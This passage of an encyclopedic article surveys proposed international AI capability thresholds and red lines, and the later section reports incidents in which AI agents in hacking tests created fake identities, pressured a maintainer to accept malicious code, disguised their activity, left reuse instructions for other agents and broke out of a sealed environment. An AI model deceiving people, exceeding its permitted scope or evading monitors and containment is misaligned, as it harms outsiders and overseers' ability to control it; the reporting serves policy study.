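# International capability thresholds and red lines for AI

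## Background: how AI models are made and what a limit can apply to

An international capability threshold for artificial intelligence is a level of AI capability at which states agree that duties, a halt or a ban will begin to apply. A red line is something that AI systems, or the people who build or use them, must not do or become under any circumstances. Researchers, campaigners, companies and some governments have proposed thresholds or red lines, mostly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. What such a limit can apply to depends on how developers make these models and what happens to them afterwards.

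### From computing power to release

A frontier model is a neural network, which contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine the strength of the connections between simple processing units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on the examples it receives. Because developers don't write the model's skills in by hand, they find out what it can do largely by testing it afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

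Developers begin by collecting and cleaning a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Pretraining produces a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs refining. Developers refine it in part through reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for outputs that score well, such as answers that human raters prefer, or mathematics and code that a program can check. They alternate between refining and testing the model until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they connect the model to other software, including filters, web access and the "scaffolding" that lets it plan, use tools and work through long tasks as an agent.

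A company can release a model in several ways. It may sell access over the internet while keeping the weights private, publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them, or give the model only to its own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment matters for any limit because a rule that applies only at the point of sale does not cover a model that its maker uses only internally. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

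Some developers now attach conditions to the stages of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend), as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

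Few organisations can do this work. Building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, by the safety report's estimate. The most capable models come mostly from the United States and China, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere also train general-purpose models, but the estimated compute for both is below the 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) that a California law uses to define a frontier model.

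As of December 2026, the best AI models can do work that no human had managed. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model, with suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

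Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and OpenAI still describes it as a future development. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. Landymore reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has voiced concern that the technology could be close to that point.

### Inputs, capabilities, behaviours and uses

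A limit can apply to the inputs used to train a model, which are chips, data and, above all, compute. A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can work out how much compute the training will use before the model exists.

A limit can instead apply to capabilities, meaning what a system can do when somebody competent tries to get it to. Behaviours are what the system actually does, especially unprompted. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), similarly distinguishes what a system can do from its "propensities", such as its willingness to take risks or its usual way of solving problems. A locksmith can burgle a house, but finding out whether the locksmith does so requires a different kind of evidence.

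Lastly, a limit can apply to how people use a system. Such a limit binds the person, company or army using the system and does not change the system itself.

Limits on use, behaviour and capability would apply differently to biological weapons. A ban on use forbids people from seeking a model's help to make such a weapon. A rule on behaviour requires the model to refuse these requests, no matter who asks or how cleverly. A limit on capability requires that the model be unable to give serious help even after someone has removed its refusals. This is a concern with downloadable models because their safeguards are easier to remove.

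Writers on red lines often use only two categories. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, divides red lines into unacceptable uses, which constrain deployers and users, and unacceptable behaviours, which constrain the design of the system. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement, makes the same division but describes behaviours as "what the AI systems can do". This treats capability as part of behaviour, although limits on the two differ greatly in practice. A developer can meet a limit on behaviour by training a model not to use a skill, but can meet a limit on capability only by removing the skill or not building the model.

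### Lines that forbid and thresholds that trigger

A red line prohibits something, while a capability threshold marks the level at which a measure, possibly a mild one, starts to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy, which defines a capability threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability" that signals more risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. A model reaches one such level when it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works for the company remotely. In that definition, Anthropic commits to having better safeguards in place if a model reaches the level, but not to staying below it.

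Astra shows how a threshold works in practice. OpenAI judged it to be the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own framework, which triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. In a passage that the Global Call quotes, the same framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the critical standard. One threshold can therefore trigger a temporary halt and then a set of duties. It could also trigger a permanent ban, which would make it a red line drawn at a level of capability.

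People use the term "red line" loosely enough to cause misunderstanding. Field and colleagues defined it for their interviewees as a limit that, if crossed, "should trigger a big response" by developers or governments. That is closer to a threshold than to a prohibition. One supporter of red lines may therefore want a ban, while another wants a limit that triggers a response.

Laws and company policies have so far taken different approaches to limiting AI. Schwab and colleagues examined 127 prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, India and Brazil, and found that none defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 name no means of detecting a breach, a markedly higher share than among the conditional ones. This is probably because conditional prohibitions tend to be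 part of regulatory regimes that already have supervisors, whereas absolute ones are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints.

### Four cases

A ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions is a limit on how AI is used. It binds governments and armed forces, and it would apply to a crude program as much as to a frontier model. No laboratory test of a model could show whether a state was complying, because the evidence is in the chain of command. The ban suits a red line because it takes nothing useful away from anyone outside the military.

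With a model that can copy itself to other machines, the wording decides. A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, which Field and colleagues quote, holds that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". That is a limit on behaviour. The Global Call's example would forbid the development of systems *capable* of replicating themselves without authorisation, which reads as a limit on capability. Testers would have to check the two differently. For the capability, they would order the model, inside a sealed environment, to establish itself on a second machine and see whether it succeeds. For the behaviour, they would give it unrelated work and watch whether it tries. (If a person orders a model to spread across the internet, there is a use to forbid as well.)

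A strict ban on the capability to self-replicate would also rule out much of what customers want from an agent, because moving files to a server and starting a program there is ordinary systems administration. A ban on the behaviour avoids this problem but requires assurance about everything the model might do, which is harder to provide. According to the post on the OECD site, self-replication is easier to define than "power-seeking" because it consists of identifiable actions, but developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will not cross a given red line. National rules on the wider danger of losing control of AI also differ in what they limit. Schwab and colleagues found an Emirati ban on systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people, limits on self-replication in New South Wales, a requirement in India for human approval of critical autonomous actions,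 and a European duty on developers not to proceed.

A limit on the number of operations used in a training run is a limit on inputs. California uses such a figure as a threshold, so a developer who passes it takes on duties but breaks no law by doing so. A state could also make the figure a red line and forbid any larger run. In both cases the number stands in for capability, so the rule is also indirectly a limit on capability, and it is only as good as the link between the two. That link has been weakening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements had come increasingly from post-training, and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

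If a model that outperforms all humans at research needs a limit, the limit would apply to its capability. That capability is not harmful in itself, and the model might only be used to develop vaccines. A limit could apply to a use if a company had the model work on its own successor, because that could start recursive self-improvement. Landymore also reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which restricts that use but not the capability. People who expect safeguards to catch up will want a threshold for the capability, with conditions for passing it, while those who doubt that anyone could control such a system will want a red line.

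### Why cognitive capability is the contentious object

Cognitive capability means ability at mental work in general, rather than at one dangerous skill such as helping to make a weapon. Burnell and colleagues break it into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then place each system on the human distribution for each faculty, regardless of how it gets its results. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) similarly sets the bar for general intelligence at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains.

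A limit on cognitive capability would set how far along or beyond such a scale a system may go. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such a limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under their proposal, companies would agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and loosen the limit as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

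Limiting general ability is difficult because the same ability serves good and bad ends. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the essay that makes the proposal, credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases, and calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Under a ban on AI launch authority, states would give up one practice, but under a cap on general ability they would give up, or at least postpone, whatever a more able system would have discovered. The few companies and countries at the frontier would bear that loss first.

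Researchers also disagree about whether limits should apply to capability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. The harm from a cyberattack, for instance, depends on who attacks, what they attack and how well the target defends itself, so a higher test score does not translate directly into more damage. This is a sound objection to inferring danger directly from a benchmark score. It is weaker when the concern is losing control of the system itself, because the system could then cause harm without a human attacker.

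Thresholds are also hard to measure. A system that outperforms everyone in a sample may not outperform every human, and Burnell and colleagues point out that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is difficult to quantify. One forecaster told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. Another researcher feared that a line drawn too early would block beneficial work, and that one drawn too late would be useless. Their interviewees disagreed about red lines for autonomous AI research, although 20 of the 25 ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

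Legislators have mostly prohibited particular uses of AI. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of those on use are binding, compared with a fifth of those on capability. Evaluators can test a model for a capability before it goes on sale, but authorities can enforce a ban on use only after someone has broken it, which is too late to prevent irreversible harm.

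## Red lines proposed and agreed so far

Since 2021, states, scientists, companies and campaigners have written international texts that set out red lines for AI or call for them. The specific limits that states have accepted are on how AI is used, as in most national laws. Proposals to limit capability have come mainly from scientists and campaigners.

### Texts from 2021 to 2024

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has the widest support. All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, when the United States was not a member. Its clearest prohibition is that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their conduct and treating them better or worse for it. The rule applies mostly to governments, but UNESCO recommendations are not legally binding, so a state that ignores it faces no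 penalty.

Chinese and Western scientists went much further at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), named for the International Dialogues on AI Safety that produced it, they proposed five lines:

- No AI system should have the ability to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This covers building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies.
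- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

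The full text of the first red line includes the words "be able to", so it limits capability. A model that could copy itself without help would cross it even if it never tried to. The red lines on cyberattacks and deception also limit capability, and only the one on power-seeking limits behaviour alone. Field and colleagues quote a shorter version of the first red line, which limits behaviour instead of capability.

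The scientists also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would immediately start registering models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. The burden of proof would fall on developers, who would have to show that their systems would not cross a line. IDAIS gave no figures for the thresholds, and its statement is not binding, even on its signatories.

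Two months later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, pledged to publish thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper this is a stronger commitment than any government has made, since it can require a company not to build a model. But each company sets its own thresholds, in its own safety framework, and judges for itself whether its models have reached them.

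At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed their own statement. They agreed to work on identifying the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples included models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. The signatories included the United States but not China. The ministers wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit ended without agreed thresholds.

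In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only specific red line on AI that the heads of state of both the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have endorsed. The understanding is recorded in the two governments' accounts of the conversation, and there is no treaty text or means of verification.

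### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

By 2025, states had agreed to forbid a few uses of AI, and companies had promised to set their own limits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was an attempt to turn these commitments into one agreement. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign. They launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, where the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa discussed red lines in an opening address, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*.

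The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines "by the end of 2026", and to ensure that they are operational and have robust enforcement mechanisms. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (the main prize in computer science) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, also signed.

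The campaign gives six examples of red lines on uses. They would prohibit:

- handing nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions, to AI
- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deploying AI that deceives people into thinking they are talking to a human
- using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or to draw minors into hidden or manipulative interactions
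- deploying systems that are more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations.

Its four examples on behaviours would prohibit:

- the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks
- deploying systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction
- developing or deploying systems capable of copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation
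- developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control of them.

The example on cyberattacks shows how quickly a red line can become outdated. It covers AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. OpenAI's Astra can already find and exploit new flaws in many well-defended systems, so this line would now depend largely on what counts as an "uncontrolled release".

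These are only examples. The organisers write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and they leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. They also left human extinction out of the text because they expected the word "extinction" to put off heads of state. Both choices made the coalition larger. But a signature only shows support for having some red lines, and two signatories may disagree about every specific one.

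The campaign's best evidence of agreement comes from six workshops that it held in five countries. According to the *Global Call*, the same six risk domains came up independently at every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* gives a fuller record of one of these workshops, held in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. It lists seven domains from that session. These cover all six of the campaign's domains, with manipulation and children's safety merged into one, and two that the participants added: AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. "Independently" overstates the agreement, though, because the campaign's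 own organisers convened the workshops and the London session explicitly built on the Global Call.

It is also much easier to agree on a domain than on a specific line. The Future Society cautions that participants did not all agree on the specific red lines in its record. On loss of control, participants discussed banning systems that update their own weights in real time, and denying advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on. But some pointed out that developers already use AI to train and improve other AI in a continuous process, so any limit on it would look arbitrary. They also expected governments and companies to claim national security exemptions, and thought any universal line in this domain would first require coordination between the United States and China.

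In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against the development of uncontrollable AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which is much narrower than the Global Call. The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Global Call has no red line on superintelligence as such, although its red line on self-improvement would block one route to it.

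The October statement calls for a ban on developing AI above a certain level of capability and sets conditions for lifting it. It does not specify how to measure that level before a developer reaches it, or who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. Like the Global Call, it is a non-binding petition.

### What governments did in 2026

The Global Call came with a suggested timetable. States could endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every country, could then define clear and verifiable lines in an outcome document at its July meeting in Geneva. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would consider a resolution welcoming the lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would start treaty negotiations through a joint ministerial statement.

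Neither meeting gave the campaign what it had hoped for. In its own account of progress since the launch, the campaign mentions a workshop in Delhi during the summit but no endorsement by states. More than two months after the Geneva meeting, its organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations.

Red lines became a more urgent subject after an accident in July, when one of OpenAI's models broke out of its sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 September, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on things AI should never be permitted to do.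 He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits, according to *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (Arete News, 2026).

As a rough test for when a limit has been passed, Türk suggested that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. This uses behaviour as a measure of capability, which is a problem because the two behaviours need very different levels of skill. Escaping from a well-built test environment does take considerable skill, but a fairly weak model with access to somebody's email could attempt blackmail. A threshold based on such incidents would also take effect only after something had gone wrong.

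Two weeks later, a group of governments used the phrase "capability thresholds" in a joint text. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September with 22 signatories: leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

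This text comes closer to an international capability threshold than any other by a group of governments, but it is still a long way from one. The leaders do not say which capabilities they mean or at what level. If a developer crossed a threshold, the consequence would be a meeting. The leaders commit only to "explore" an institution, which a government can do for years. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at the launch.

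AI took up much of the General Assembly, which opened that week. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in a farewell address to world leaders. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, while President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, none of which is a limit on AI.

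On 24 September, CeSIA and The Future Society, which organised the Global Call, published the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) with AI Safety Connect, a group that runs meetings on AI safety alongside diplomatic events. Their main demand is to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) "until it can be done safely". They object that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and they want governments to use those limits as the starting point for a common, independently verified threshold. An authority with enforcement powers would require developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, even when they use those systems only internally.

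The organisers, who had declined to back any particular line in 2025, backed one a year later, on a capability that companies were already warning about. They welcomed the leaders' call, which more than 27 heads of state and government supported by then, and asked all of those leaders to open negotiations on thresholds "now".

The governments' next joint text moved towards testing and shutdown procedures instead. Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Its signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to build in ways of stopping any model they control, including models still in training or used only by their own staff.

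That last pledge comes closer than any of the year's other agreements to one of the Global Call's examples, the ban on systems that people cannot shut down, but it is weaker in two ways. It does not cover copies of a model whose weights a company has published, because the company no longer controls them. It also allows a developer to install a shutdown mechanism without showing that the model could not get around it, whereas the Global Call's line would forbid building a model that could.

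The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six initial signatory states. The version that the Dutch government posted the next day lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also adds "verification" to the areas where the signatories see an urgent need for results, and lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. CeSIA complained that the declaration is weak. It contains no shared risk limits, so a signatory could comply fully and still build a model of any capability.

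Guterres set a new date on 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, when he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should settle on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", shared ways of assessing and checking the dangers, and safeguards to match them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A baseline of this kind could include a capability threshold, though Guterres did not propose one. He also said that the decision to use nuclear weapons "must rest with human beings alone".

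#### Autonomous weapons

States are close to negotiating a binding red line on only one subject, weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols prohibit or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. At a New York forum cosponsored by six governments, ministers and UN officials then called for negotiations to begin in November (Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

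Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations on AI weapons in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. The Peruvian diplomat who chairs the relevant committee preferred a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 24 November, Guterres repeated the call for negotiations to start urgently, four days after the scheduled end of the conference that was to decide on the mandate.

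Even on the faster schedule, states would not have a draft protocol until 2027, although this limit on use has very wide support. The seven countries' proposal did not yet specify any prohibitions. A limit on general capability would start with far less agreement.

#### The United States, China and Britain

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have mostly dealt with each other directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could be useful in an emergency, and the two countries can operate it without agreeing on what AI may do.

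Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so for now it depends on Bessent's description. If the agreement holds, it would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear launch to military decisions in general.

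*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes Britain's plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The United States and China, both G20 members, have used similar words. Negotiators would still have to decide what a developer must do, or stop doing, to comply.

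### Which lines bind anyone

The table below sorts the main texts by who accepted them and what they limit. None of them is legally binding.

| Text | Who accepted it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | 193 states | Uses: social scoring, mass surveillance |
| Beijing statement (2024) | Individual scientists | Mostly capabilities |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | 16 companies at launch | Severe risks, at thresholds each company sets |
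| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | 27 states and the EU | Nothing yet; ministers agreed to work on thresholds |
| US-China understanding (2024) | Two presidents | One use: nuclear launch decisions |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | Individuals and organisations | Uses and behaviours, as examples only |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Individuals | One capability: superintelligence |
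| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (2026) | Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission at launch | Nothing directly; crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting |
| Paris declaration (2026) | Nine states and nine companies | No capability; developers promise testing and shutdown mechanisms |

The binding rules are in legislation and treaties. The European Union's AI Act bans certain AI applications within the EU. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit their capabilities.

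A supplier can also impose a red line by contract, though it binds only the customer who signs. According to the *Global Call*, in early 2026 Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War that barred domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to lift either restriction. Both restrictions resemble the campaign's own examples of red lines.

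No state has accepted an international limit on AI capability itself, and the national prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues examined set no capability threshold either. Governments have endorsed the idea of thresholds twice, in Seoul in 2024 and in the leaders' call of September 2026, without specifying a level either time. The Beijing scientists and the signatories of the October 2025 statement named capabilities that they said nobody should build, but they had no power to enforce those limits.

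The Global Call's deadline is 31 December 2026. As of early December, governments have not agreed on a set of red lines or taken the smaller steps in the campaign's timetable, and no body exists that could enforce red lines. The leaders' call in September was a joint statement by willing states, but it did not launch negotiations. If states meet Guterres's request for a framework within a year, they will have an agreement by November 2027, almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

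## The argument for a shared threshold on AI capability

Most calls for thresholds and red lines are only a page or two long, and they leave out much of the reasoning that leads from a danger to an international limit. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Beyond some level of capability, AI could cause irreversible harm across borders, including the loss of human control.
2. No state can protect itself from that harm alone.
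3. Competition pushes each developer past the point at which it would stop if the others held back.
4. A line that rivals name in advance gives them something to coordinate on.
5. So agreeing on the line deserves priority now.

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives endorsed something close to the first premise by signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement ranks the risk but gives no reason to think that a threshold would reduce it, so a person could sign it and still reject the conclusion above. The other premises have to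 make that connection, and the fourth is the hardest to defend.

### Harm that nobody can undo

No AI system has yet caused irreversible harm on an international scale, so the first premise rests on extrapolation from smaller failures. One of the best documented took place in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine exercise in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

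In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of a security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

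AISI's choices made the incident more likely. It had given the agents open internet access, switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge legitimately. In other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of bounds.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in a simulated copy to test whether the model had taken the outsiders for part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave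 similar results. Anthropic rates the behaviour as severe, as Arghire reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they more often said they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. The answer matters for the first premise. If training explains it, a more capable model need not be more dangerous, but if awareness does, tests are becoming less informative as models become more capable.

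Such behaviour seems to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, although an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four cases, and using Claude to review the behaviour of Claude models is not ideal.

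OpenAI's July accident was a more serious containment failure, because its models broke out of their sealed environment before compromising parts of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded by immediately stopping frontier models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. Its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes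 that a top-priority alert is false.

A month later, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's monitoring also relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. Invalid reasons like those Mythos 5 gave in the replays could mislead a monitor.

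The argument for extrapolating from these failures is that a more capable agent might not have been stopped. AISI writes that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop such an agent. An agent better at hacking and deception would probably have done real damage in the same position. But permanent loss of human control is a much bigger step. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment, and staff ended the runs without difficulty once they noticed the problem. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* notes that in all of these incidents, the models were taking tests of their hacking ability with safeguards deliberately off. Most importantly, the incidents do not show how capable a model would have to be to cause irreversible harm. Today's models have not caused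 such harm, but nobody knows how far they are from that level.

### Protection within borders

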